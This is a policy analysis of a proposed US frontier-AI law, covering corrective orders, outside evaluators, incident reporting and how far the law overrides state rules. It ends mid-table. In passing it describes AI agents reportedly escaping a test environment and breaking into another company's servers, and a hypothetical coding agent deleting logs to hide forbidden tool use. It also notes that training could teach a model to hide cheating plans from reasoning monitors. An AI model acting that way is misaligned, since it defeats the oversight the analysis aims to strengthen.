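Under the July bill, a company could refuse to fix safeguards that an IVO found inadequate, and federal officials could not force it to act unless a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan's November revision would let officials order the company to fix the safeguards. It would also give outside evaluators a stronger position, widen incident reporting and create a new office in the Commerce Department.

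### What a corrective order could require

If a developer failed to reduce risk adequately, officials, presumably in the Commerce Department, could issue a corrective order requiring a specific change to its safeguards, policies or monitoring. For example, they might tell a company to let fewer employees copy its model weights, or to keep better records of what its AI agents do during tests. Civil penalties and court orders would enforce the corrective order.

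The court orders are probably a stronger threat than the daily penalties. If the maximum penalty stayed at the July bill's usual $1 million a day, a company with Anthropic's revenue could ignore an order for a year and pay only about two days' sales in penalties. If a company defies a court order, a judge can hold it in contempt, keep raising the fine until it complies, and jail executives who refuse to obey.

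Regulators in other industries can already order corrections without showing that disaster is about to happen. Bank regulators can order a bank to correct unsafe practices long before it runs out of money, and the Federal Aviation Administration can make airlines repair a faulty part before it causes a crash.

Officials' power to order corrections depends heavily on what "adequately" means. The July bill's cost-benefit test would let a company with a very valuable model skip a cheap, effective safeguard. If Trahan keeps that test, officials could struggle to issue corrective orders, because such a company could argue that it had reduced risk adequately.

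The same problem would affect the evaluators. The July House text defines the corrective actions in an IVO's report as those "necessary to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation. An IVO that applied this test literally might not recommend such a safeguard. Trahan could avoid this by defining adequate mitigation to include any precaution that costs much less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

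### A refused correction, from day 30

In the earlier example, a company receives a critical IVO report on 1 March and refuses to reduce the number of employees who can copy its model weights. By 31 March, day 30, the Under Secretary has that report, the company's account of its response and the IVO's opinion that the response is inadequate.

Now suppose the danger is serious but not imminent. A thief who got the weights could use the model to help design a pathogen, but nobody has tried to steal them, and the company's other defenses would stop most attackers.

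Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the company had made the correction. If the new report arrived on 7 May and the usual timetable applied, the company would have until 21 May to explain again that it would not do so. It would have to cooperate with the assessment or face a penalty, but it could keep refusing to make the correction.

Publicity might not help much either. The company would have to publish the first report by 31 March, but it could redact details to protect cybersecurity or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". It could cite both grounds to redact a weakness in how it guards its weights. The public might learn only that the IVO had found a security problem and that the company disagreed about the solution. Federal and state attorneys general could challenge the redactions as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days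 to review them, but a successful challenge would not make the weights more secure.

The Under Secretary could also tighten the minimum requirements for every large developer's frontier AI framework. This would require publishing a proposed rule, taking public comments and responding to them, which commonly takes a year or more. The rule would also impose the same limit on companies that might not need it. In the meantime, the IVO would report again by about 1 September and could repeat its recommendation.

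Under the November revision, officials could act on the first report. If they found that the company had not adequately reduced the risk, they could order it to let fewer employees copy the weights. If it still refused, the government could seek civil penalties and a court order. The company might instead propose another safeguard, such as hardware that prevents anyone from copying the weights without a second person's approval. Officials would have to decide whether that was good enough, a kind of technical judgment that the July bill largely left to the IVO.

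Changing the facts changes how much the new power adds:

| Situation on 31 March | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| The company refuses, and the danger is not imminent | More assessments and some publicity | A corrective order, with penalties and a court behind it |
| The company refuses, but its own framework had promised the change | A penalty or injunction for breaking the framework | A corrective order as well, if the July duty remains |
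| The company refuses, and the danger is imminent | An emergency order | Depends on how Trahan connects the two powers |
| The evaluator approves the safeguards, but officials disagree | A second assessment | Unclear whether officials could order a change that no evaluator had recommended |

The last row could be important. If officials can act only on an evaluator's recommendation, a lenient evaluator can prevent a corrective order by approving weak safeguards. If they can act on their own findings, they need enough staff to produce findings that would survive a lawsuit.

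### Outside evaluators

A recommendation that officials can enforce is much more useful to the public than one a company can ignore, but it also gives the company more reason to want a lenient evaluator. Under the July bill, each top-tier company picks and pays its own IVO. The revision would add ways for the government to assign evaluators.

The July bill contains a limited version of this. The Under Secretary can order a special assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and the text refers to "a licensed IVO", which need not be the one the company hired. A government lawyer could argue that this lets the Under Secretary send in a second IVO of the government's choosing. The company could reply that the provision covers only the IVO it already has. The bill also doesn't specify how the Under Secretary would choose a second IVO or who would pay for it.

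Some evidence suggests that assigning auditors works. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with the private auditors who check factories' pollution. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had some of their readings rechecked. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment may not explain all of the improvement, and measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a frontier model is safe.

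Randomly assigning evaluators would also be harder in frontier AI. Gujarat had many factories and auditors, while the July bill's top tier has about five companies, and very few organizations can evaluate their models. An evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems, so frequent rotation could make assessments worse. The government might do better to let companies choose their regular evaluator and to assign a second one itself when it has doubts.

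The revision would guarantee evaluators access to what they need. The July bill largely does this already, with a penalty for companies that refuse. The guarantee would mostly preserve that right unless it also narrowed a company's power to impose its own security rules on evaluators, or settled who decides what information an assessment requires.

The revision would also require evaluators to recommend corrections. The July text only requires an IVO's report to include "any" corrective actions it recommends, which a cautious IVO could read as permission to recommend none. The July rules on revoking licenses already give an IVO a strong reason to recommend something, but the November duty would apply even if nobody tried to revoke a license.

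Requiring evaluators to name the correction would also give officials something concrete to enforce. An evaluator might otherwise write that "access controls remain a concern", which is hard to turn into an order. Evaluators could still make vague recommendations, so Trahan's text should require enough detail for a company to know when it has finished the correction.

### Near misses, deception and critical infrastructure

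Officials can order a correction only if they know about a problem, but evaluators visit only periodically. The revision would require developers to report three kinds of events that the July bill covers partly or not at all.

The first is a near miss. The July bill requires a report if someone gains unauthorized access to model weights, but not if an intruder gets close and fails. The bill also covers loss of control without defining the term. In late May, about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, an OpenAI team noticed some of what the company's agents were doing with Artifactory. OpenAI could have argued that this was a misconfigured tool and not a loss of control. A duty to report near misses would make that argument much harder to defend.

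When the July bill came out, Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, said in a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office that a model's escape from its test environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." That escape reached another company, so someone outside OpenAI was going to find out. But a near miss usually has no outside victim, so the government may hear of it only from the developer or one of its employees.

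Employees who reported a problem would be taking a risk, because the July bill does not protect whistleblowers. ARI also complained that the bill gave them no way to report violations of the law. Its confidential channel is only for critical safety incidents, so an employee who knew that the company was ignoring its framework would have no designated place to report it before an incident occurred.

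The second kind of event is a model deceiving its developer. The July bill covers deception only if, among other conditions, it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose a coding agent deletes part of a log to hide that it used a forbidden tool. The developer could decide that the tool was harmless, catastrophic risk had not increased, and it had nothing to report. The November change would add the most to the July bill if it removed the catastrophic-risk condition. A developer might then have to report hundreds of minor cases, but officials could see whether deception was becoming more common or more skillful.

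The third is an incident that affects critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals. If a model disrupted a city's water treatment for six hours and nobody was hurt, the July bill might not require a report. The damage would be far below $1 billion, and if a person had told the model to do it, the developer would arguably not have lost control. The revision would cover such an incident, though its reach will depend on whether "affecting" includes cases like a chatbot giving a hospital clerk bad advice.

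The July bill's 72-hour deadline starts only when a developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so a company that monitors its models badly might never be late. The November revision would also make developers liable for incidents they should have known about. This standard, called constructive knowledge, is familiar from negligence cases. For example, a supermarket can be liable for a puddle its staff never noticed if a reasonable store would have found it.

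OpenAI's own alert came eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could say that its deadline under the July bill started with the alert. Under the revision, the government could argue that a careful developer would have noticed an attack by its own models within a day or two. OpenAI might answer that no industry standard existed because nobody had seen an incident like it before, but that defense would get weaker with each new incident.

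It isn't clear whether "liable" means a penalty for failing to report an incident or a duty to pay the people it harmed. A penalty is more likely, since this is a change to the reporting rules and Trahan has a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, on who pays for harm caused by AI agents. A duty to pay those harmed would be a much larger change.

Combining wider reporting with corrective orders may also make companies reluctant to report. Aviation has dealt with this by separating reporting from enforcement. Pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI developer would be reporting to the department that could use the report as grounds for an order. It would still have an incentive to report, because liability for what it should have known makes silence riskier.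 Trahan could strengthen that incentive by reducing penalties for companies that report quickly.

Clearer confidentiality rules for incident reports would also help. The July bill exempts IVO reports from federal freedom-of-information requests but has no equivalent exemption for incident reports, though the Under Secretary must restrict them to staff with a specific need for them. The public would get only anonymized totals, in an annual report starting by January 2028. If developers must also describe attacks that nearly succeeded, they will want more assurance that rivals and hackers can't obtain the details through records requests.

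### The Office of AI Security

The revision would set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. The July bill instead has an Under Secretary for AI Security whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints alone. An assistant secretary normally ranks below an under secretary, but Senate confirmation makes the appointment stronger.

One advantage of Senate confirmation is that it would remove a legal objection to the under secretary's corrective orders. The Constitution lets Congress allow department heads to appoint "inferior" officers, but officials who make final decisions for the government that no superior can review generally need Senate confirmation. The July bill reserves emergency orders for the Secretary, who is Senate-confirmed. If the under secretary in the July bill had issued corrective orders that no superior could reverse,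 companies would have had a good argument that the orders were invalid.

It would also give the official somewhat more independence. A Commerce Secretary who disliked an order could dismiss July's under secretary, but only the president can fire a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Senators could also publicly question a nominee about ties to AI companies and when they would use the new power. A president who opposes strict enforcement could still nominate someone who agrees or leave the post empty.

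The new assistant secretary's post could stay vacant long after Congress creates it. The Senate did not confirm the first director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until July 2013, three years after Congress created the bureau. The law on acting officials may not help here, because it is written for posts that someone has left, not for new ones. Congress could let the Secretary exercise the office's powers until the first assistant secretary takes over. Otherwise, there could be a year or more when the law allows corrective orders but nobody can issue them.

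Even with a confirmed leader, the office would need staff who understand model training, computer security and biological weapons well enough to question both a developer and its evaluator before ordering a correction. The July bill authorized no money and no special pay for its new under secretary. AI companies pay people with these skills several times a normal federal salary, so an office offering standard government pay would probably struggle to hire them. The above-scale pay in the June draft would help this office more than the one in the July bill, which had fewer decisions to make.

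The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the government has to such a staff. The June draft gave the center its own subtitle, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Outside this bill, the center's role in the administration's AI Action Plan includes helping to refine the military's rules for responsible AI and to write a standard on AI assurance for intelligence agencies, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025).

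Congress may also change the center. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) prepared text for H.R. 9363 that would have the Secretary of Commerce, acting through an under secretary for standards and innovation, establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation. If both proposals became law, the department would have an Office of AI Security and a Center for AI Security and Innovation under different officials. Both would need to test frontier models and would recruit from the same small group of experts.

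The center could sensibly test models and write methods while the office issues orders. Companies have worked with the center voluntarily, and they might share less if its scientists also decided whether to penalize them. But a strict separation would make the office depend on another agency's staff for its most important judgments. Lawmakers would need to specify at least whether the office can require the center's help and whether the center must tell the office about dangers it finds in voluntary tests.

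### What the full text must settle

The July section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan made the bill look more complete than it is. The office wrote that IVOs would have access to a company's materials "at any time", but the bill provides "timely access upon request" to what is reasonably necessary. The summary mentioned a penalty for developers that violate the IVO rules but did not discuss recommended corrections, all of which a company could apparently refuse without paying a penalty.

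Trahan's November summary leaves six major questions about corrective orders open.

The July bill requires "adequate evidence" for an emergency order when a company requests a hearing. That standard is vague and probably low, which makes some sense in an emergency. For a slower process, Congress might require officials to show that the safeguards are more likely than not inadequate. It should also decide whether officials must prove that the correction would work. If they don't have to, they could impose an expensive change that does nothing. But if they had to prove it with much confidence, they might never be able to order an untried safeguard.

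The July timetable sets deadlines for the company and the IVO up to day 30 but none for the Under Secretary after that, so a corrective order could come on day 31 or never. The time a company gets to comply should probably depend on the correction, since removing employees' copying rights might take a day and rebuilding a data center's security could take a year.

If the text doesn't cover appeals, a company could ordinarily challenge a final order in a federal district court, where a judge would decide whether it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force unless the judge paused it. A pause could decide the dispute, because a lawsuit can easily last a year and companies replace their best models within months. But if the danger isn't imminent, officials have little excuse for denying a company a hearing before they issue the order.

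The July bill sets a maximum penalty of $1 million a day for breaking the IVO rules and $10 million a day for violating an emergency order. The maximum for violating a corrective order could reasonably fall anywhere in between. It is also unclear whether state attorneys general could sue to enforce a corrective order. They can sue to enforce the IVO rules but not emergency orders.

The July bill requires an IVO only for very large frontier developers. If corrective orders depend on an IVO's findings, they may reach only about five companies. A smaller developer could train a dangerous model and face no order until the danger became imminent. Extending the power to every frontier developer would fix that, but officials would need another source of evidence about the smaller ones.

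Emergency powers could be the hardest drafting problem. Section 8(l) of the July bill makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials to limit a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Trahan keeps that clause unchanged, a company could fight a corrective order by arguing that its model was more dangerous than officials had claimed, because only an emergency order would be valid if the risk was imminent. The July bill would help the company by defining "imminent" so loosely that it could cover any present risk of a catastrophe.

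Trahan could solve this by adding a sentence stating that section 8 does not limit corrective orders. Conversely, officials might use a corrective order to avoid the July bill's protections for companies. An order to stop using a model until its safeguards are fixed is in effect a suspension. Without a limit, officials could impose one indefinitely, without proving imminent danger or renewing it every 90 days. The text could bar corrective orders from halting a model altogether, or apply the emergency procedures to any that do.

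### Whether officials could choose the right fix

The best argument for corrective orders is that waiting until a danger is imminent may be too late. Officials can't recall stolen weights, and an emergency order has no effect on copies that strangers have already downloaded. In OpenAI's case, cutting the package store off from the internet in June would have been an easy correction to a problem that did not yet look like an emergency.

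Corrective orders might suit some developers. A company that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if a rival can ignore the same advice and release its model sooner. A company in trouble would usually rather be ordered to fix one weakness than have its main product suspended.

The strongest objection is that federal officials may not know what to order. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, that frontier companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". They warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, and that those that wait may leave society exposed. The report does not assess Trahan's revision.

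A mistaken order could waste money and make a model's misbehavior harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. Suppose a model's reasoning includes plans to cheat on its tests, and an official orders the company to train the model until such plans disappear. The model might learn to cheat without writing the plans down, in which case the company would lose one of its best warnings even though it had complied with the order.

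Singer and colleagues also partly answer the objection. Under the approach they support, companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify the companies' claims, which requires less expertise than designing the safeguards. Corrective orders could divide the work in a similar way. The evaluator would identify the problem and recommend a correction, the company could propose an alternative, and officials would choose between them. Officials could also order a result and leave the method to the company, for example by requiring that no single employee be able to copy the weights.

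The July bill also weakens the objection to this power, because it already requires the Secretary to describe a corrective action in an emergency order if one could end the danger. Anyone who trusts officials to do that within days, with a major product offline, should more readily trust them to make a slower decision after an outside evaluation. An order to one company is also easier to reverse than a rule for the whole industry, so a mistake is less likely to become permanent.

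But officials can't automatically approve an evaluator's recommendations. The Supreme Court has allowed private organizations to advise federal agencies as long as the agency keeps the final decision. If the office signed every recommendation without examining it, a company could argue that a private evaluator was exercising government power. The office would therefore need enough expertise to reject bad advice, and a record showing that it sometimes did. Trahan does not appear to have explained publicly how the office would get that expertise.

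## The November revision: stronger state laws stay in force

Section 9 of the July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, even where those duties were stricter than the federal ones. Trahan's November revision would override only state standards that are weaker than the federal ones. Stronger state standards would stay in force, and states could pass new ones later.

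A floor also fits Trahan's own June argument, that protection should not depend on a person's zip code, better than the July ceiling did.

How much the change would affect a company depends on how the federal duties compare with the three frontier safety laws that states have passed. The federal duties are stricter on several points.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was still waiting for the governor's signature in June but appears to have become law since. An Illinois bill becomes law unless the governor vetoes it within 60 days, and in November Singer and colleagues wrote that SB 53 had already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

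All three laws use the July bill's threshold of 10^26 operations and put most of their duties on large developers. California counts a developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use much the same cutoff, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The July bill combines revenue with AI spending over three years, so each test covers some companies that the other misses. A company with annual sales of $600 million and annual AI development spending of $300 million would count as large in all three states, but it would fall short of the July bill's $1 billion spending minimum. A research company with annual sales of $30 million and annual AI spending of $2 billion would count as large under the July bill but not under the state laws.

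Large developers in all three states must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days. The July bill includes very similar duties and also has the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for a framework's contents.

The laws differ more on incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. But the state laws generally require a report only if the incident has caused harm. In California, for example, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face six months after SB 53 took effect. Because nobody was hurt, the law may well have required no report, though the July bill would have required one.

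Only Illinois requires outside audits. According to CSIS, California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, and New York legislators dropped one after fierce opposition. Both states now ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside assessor. Illinois, unlike the July bill, has no licensing system for auditors.

Whether federal or state penalties would be tougher depends on the violation. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $3 million for repeat violations. The July bill also sets a limit of $1 million per violation of its transparency, reporting and audit duties, but it counts each day separately. If a company published its framework 40 days late, the federal maximum would be $40 million, while California's would be $1 million if a court treated the delay as one violation.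 For a single false statement by a repeat offender, the maximum would be higher in New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested in June that the same daily formula might be less stringent than the state laws, because those laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. That seems doubtful for any long delay.

In this table, "July" marks terms from the July bill's text, which Trahan could still change, and "November" marks additions from her summary.

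| | Federal | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | July: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| Published framework | July: yes, with federal minimum contents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident deadline | July: 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
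| Incidents that harm nobody | July: theft of weights and loss of control. November: near misses too | Mostly exempt | Mostly exempt | Mostly exempt |
| Outside audit | July: yearly for large developers, plus an IVO for the largest. November: ways for government to assign evaluators | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Maximum penalty | July: $1 million per violation per day for transparency, reporting and audit duties; $10 million per violation per day for violating an emergency order | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
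| Whistleblower protection | July: none | Yes | No | Yes |

### A state deadline longer than 72 hours

Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and injures one person, and the developer learns of this on 1 March, after the danger has passed. It must tell the Commerce Department by 4 March under the federal 72-hour rule, and California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March under SB 53.

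California's deadline is weaker than the federal one, so the November revision would preempt it. It is unclear how much of the rest of SB 53 would also be preempted. A company could argue that the state's whole reporting duty is, which would leave California's emergency officials with no report of their own. The July bill lets a state's attorney general opt in to receive federal incident reports, but the attorney general does not run emergency services.

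California could reply that the federal law removes only the extra time, so the company must meet the federal deadline and still report to the state within 15 days. This reading makes more sense, because the company can obey both laws by sending the same report to both offices on 4 March. California could also end the argument by shortening its deadline to 48 hours, which would clearly be stronger.

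New York and Illinois have a different problem, since their 72-hour deadline is only as strong as the federal one. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) compares the June draft to COPPA, the children's online privacy law. COPPA overrides "inconsistent" state law, but a federal appeals court gave states some help in *Jones v. Google*, holding that a state rule is not inconsistent just because it forbids the same conduct. Trahan could avoid the question by preserving state standards that are "at least as strong" as the federal ones.

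### A state duty with no federal counterpart

California and Illinois require frontier developers to tell certain employees about their whistleblower rights and to give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, but the July bill requires neither.

These duties should survive even if a company argues that they can't be "stronger" than a federal standard that doesn't exist, because a floor leaves a state free to act wherever Congress has set no minimum. They probably would have survived under section 9 too.

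A harder case would be a state law that bars a company from releasing a model until an outside auditor approves it. Section 9 specifically blocks such laws. Under the November revision, the state would argue that its law is a stronger version of the federal audit. The company would argue that Congress chose to leave release decisions to developers, subject to federal orders, and that a state veto would interfere with that choice.

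Courts sometimes accept such arguments even when a statute preserves state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the federal statute expressly preserved common-law claims, but the Supreme Court still blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Trahan's text should therefore specify that a state duty doesn't obstruct the federal act merely by being stricter.

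### When a state law is stricter on one point and looser on another

Suppose a state law requires an incident report within 24 hours, but only when somebody has been hurt. That law sets a stricter deadline than the federal one but covers fewer incidents.

A judge could compare the two laws as a whole, which would be risky for the states. SB 53 requires no audit and sets a long deadline for reporting incidents, so a judge might call it weaker overall and discard all of it, including its whistleblower protections.

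Comparing each provision separately would save those protections, but a company would then face the strictest deadline, audit and penalty from several laws, a combination no legislature voted for. Legislators often accept a tough provision because another is mild, and this method would ignore those bargains.

The comparison also gets harder as the provisions being compared get smaller. In the 24-hour example, a judge who separated the deadline from the list of incidents could keep the state's deadline and apply it to the federal list. The company would then have to report a theft of model weights within 24 hours even if it hurt nobody, which neither law requires. Letting both laws apply would be simpler. The company would report injuries to the state within 24 hours and everything on the federal list to Commerce within 72.

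The federal health privacy rule works much like this. Congress provided in HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law, that the rule would not displace "more stringent" state privacy laws. The Department of Health and Human Services then defined the phrase in its regulations, which set a two-step test.

The first step is to decide whether the state provision is "contrary" to the federal one. It is contrary if a hospital could not comply with both, or if the state provision obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Otherwise, both apply, and nobody needs to decide which is stronger.

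If it is contrary, the federal rule wins unless the state provision is more stringent. The regulations define this separately for each subject:

- On sharing records, a more stringent law forbids a disclosure that the federal rule would allow.
- On patients' access to their own records, it gives them greater rights.
- On record-keeping, it requires more detail or a longer retention period.
- On anything else, it gives the patient more privacy.

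For example, the federal rule normally gives hospitals 30 days to provide patients with a copy of their records. Whether a state allows 15 days or 45, a hospital can comply with both laws by meeting the shorter deadline. The HIPAA test would therefore leave SB 53's 15-day incident deadline in force. Trahan's rule seems to preempt more than HIPAA does, because it would override a weaker state standard even when a company could easily comply with both.

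Trahan could write a similar list for AI, counting a state rule as stronger if it set a shorter deadline, covered more incidents or developers, or required a more independent auditor. But HIPAA's definition is manageable partly because it serves one goal, the patient's privacy. Frontier safety rules have at least two goals that can conflict. A state rule that let companies redact less from their safety reports would give the public more information, but it might also help thieves steal a model's weights. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether that rule was stronger.

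### Who would decide

If the text doesn't assign the decision to anyone, courts will make it. A company could wait for a state to sue and then argue that the state law is preempted, or it could sue first and ask a judge to block the law. California, New York and Illinois are in three different federal appeals circuits, so courts could uphold a provision in one state and block a similar one in another until the Supreme Court settled the matter. HIPAA works this way too. The federal health department doesn't normally rule on whether a state law is more stringent, so hospitals rely on their lawyers.

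Congress could instead let the Commerce Department decide which state laws are stronger. That would be quicker, and companies would know which laws applied to them, but the answers might change with the president. California, for example, needs permission from the Environmental Protection Agency to set its own car emission standards. The first Trump administration withdrew one such permission in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. A Commerce Secretary who disliked state AI laws could call each of them weaker, although judges would no longer have to defer to that reading.

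States would be safest if their laws were presumed to stand until a court found them weaker. Companies would have to comply in the meantime, and those that later won would have borne an unnecessary expense. That expense would usually be small for reports and filings, and much larger for a ban on releasing a model.

### The case for letting states go further

In June, Brad Carson of ARI made the main argument for keeping stronger state laws when he opposed the first draft's ceiling. In a statement to Roll Call, he called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" during two decades in which Congress had stalled. He argued that a ceiling would stop them from responding to new harms in a fast-moving field. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the Washington Examiner that states should "continue to lead on AI protections."

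The record partly supports them. Three states have passed frontier safety laws, and Congress has passed none. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described states as increasingly regulating AI six months after the president warned them not to. But moving faster than Congress is a low standard. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and companies will not have to obey it until January 2027, by which time developers will have replaced several generations of models.

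States can also try things that Congress isn't ready for. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while more modest ones became law, and it argued that federal lawmakers should learn from these trials instead of treating them as an obstacle. For example, two states considered compulsory audits and backed away, but Illinois went ahead. If Illinois's audits prove cheap and useful, other states can copy them, and if they turn out to be a formality, Congress can learn that too. Singer and colleagues similarly expect California's experience with SB 53 to provide evidence for federal policy, but the July bill would have cut both states' experiments short.

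The other main argument for a federal floor is about enforcement. Under the July bill, state attorneys general would enforce federal duties, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause their suits. With a floor, California could sue under its own law without needing a federal regulation to opt in, and a weak federal case would not automatically stop the state's case.

A floor would also solve most of the July bill's timing problem. If Commerce took two years to set up its new office, or a court struck down the federal duties, stronger state laws would still apply. The problem could remain for weaker state laws, which the act would preempt. The July text would give Commerce 180 days to create a channel for incident reports. If the act preempted SB 53's 15-day rule on the day it became law, California could have neither rule in effect for up to six months. Trahan could prevent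 this by having the act preempt a state standard only when the matching federal duty takes effect.

The November change adds little for groups such as Public Knowledge, which had backed the July bill once it left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

### The case for one national standard

Congressman Jay Obernolte has been the most consistent defender of uniform rules. When he introduced the July bill, he argued in a statement from his office that Congress had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation" and give developers "clear rules of the road".

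The cost argument is most convincing for reporting after an incident. If 30 states each required a report within 72 hours, with different forms and different definitions of loss of control, a company's lawyers would be comparing 30 statutes while its engineers were still trying to contain the model. Companies already face a similar problem with data breaches, since all 50 states have their own notification laws. They manage by paying specialists, and the public gains little from the differences.

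States and Congress can reduce duplicate incident reporting while leaving stronger state laws in force. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, as long as the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. Other states could copy that clause, or Congress could require the Commerce Department to accept one report and forward it to every state that wants it.

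Conflicts between state laws, where obeying one means breaking another, are a stronger reason for uniformity. One state might require a developer to publish the details of a safety test that another requires it to keep secret. The three existing laws don't appear to create such a conflict. If two states did create one, a federal floor would not resolve it, because both rules could be stronger than the federal minimum. Congress could add a narrow override for duties that a developer can't satisfy together.

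As for competitiveness, American developers that sell in Europe already face tougher rules than any state has passed. CSIS found that the EU's system covers more models, risks and types of harm than any current state law. Reporting to California as well therefore adds little cost for a company with more than $500 million in annual sales. But if one state required a three-month audit before each launch, companies might delay their models everywhere, because they rarely build a separate one for a single state.

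Supporters of a ceiling can fairly point out that a floor would not block a state law like SB 1047, California's most demanding frontier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor could sign a similar bill. But so far there are only three state laws, all very similar, and the case for overriding them rests mostly on what other legislatures might do. That case would be much stronger if a dozen states passed laws with different definitions and approval requirements.

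### What the federal government could still sue over

Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Preemption is already a weak argument against frontier safety laws, because Congress has passed no federal law on the subject. If Congress expressly preserved stronger state laws, the argument would be even weaker, although *Geier* shows that it might not disappear.

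The government would gain one new ground for suing a state, namely that the state's standard was weaker than the federal one. Such suits would be unusual for a task force created to fight burdensome regulation.

The government could also still argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. Congress can remove that objection by authorizing the state law, but the Supreme Court has required such authorization to be unmistakably clear. Saying only that the act "does not preempt" stronger laws might not be clear enough, so Trahan would do better to state that Congress authorizes them. Even without explicit authorization, the government would have a difficult case. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, though most of the farms that had to change were in other states. SB 53 likewise applies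 the same rules to developers inside and outside California.

The First Amendment would remain a ground for challenging state laws, since Congress cannot authorize a state to violate it. But it would be awkward for the Justice Department to argue that California may not make a company publish its safety framework while also having to defend a federal law that requires almost the same thing.

The order's threats to withhold federal money from states would also be unaffected. They don't depend on preemption, so a state could win in court and still lose the money unless Trahan's text forbids the penalty.

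## The response, the rival House outline and the next Congress

On 19 November, the day Trahan released her revision, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival House bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan's plan still appears to exist only as a summary.

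### Who is behind the revision

Obernolte, who sponsored the July bill, has not formally joined the revision. Trahan says the two are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 4 December 2026). It isn't clear whether Obernolte objects to corrective orders or to keeping stronger state laws, or is waiting for the full text. The revision has no Republican sponsor for now, while the July bill had three.

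OpenAI endorsed the July bill's plan for outside safety reviews in September, and Public Knowledge backed it after the sponsors narrowed preemption. Both did so before Trahan proposed letting federal officials order corrections, so their support doesn't necessarily extend to that proposal.

Hashim and colleagues, who write the AI policy newsletter Transformer, count Trahan's revised plan among three serious federal plans, along with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues call Trahan's plan the "least prescriptive" because it has no binding federal safety standards.

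A federal standard would bind every company in advance, while a corrective order under Trahan's plan would bind one company after officials found its safeguards inadequate. Suppose five companies each let 400 employees copy their model weights. A standard could limit all five to 50 employees from the same date. Under Trahan's plan, officials would have to make a case against each company, and each could argue that its other defenses made the limit unnecessary. But officials could act against the worst of the five without first writing a rule for the whole industry.

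Hashim and colleagues also see "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", because none of the three plans would override stronger state laws. Trahan's own position has changed since June. But Maloy is the only Republican among the five lawmakers leading these plans, so the shift may be mostly among Democrats.

### What the SAFE AI Act would do

The release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, with "strong government oversight and due process". Jacobs said the bill would include civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy stressed that it would leave room for her state, Utah, to set its own safeguards.

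The discussion draft is stricter than those statements might suggest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, according to Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The table compares the two House plans. "July" marks a term from the July bill that Trahan could still change.

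| | Trahan's revision | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|
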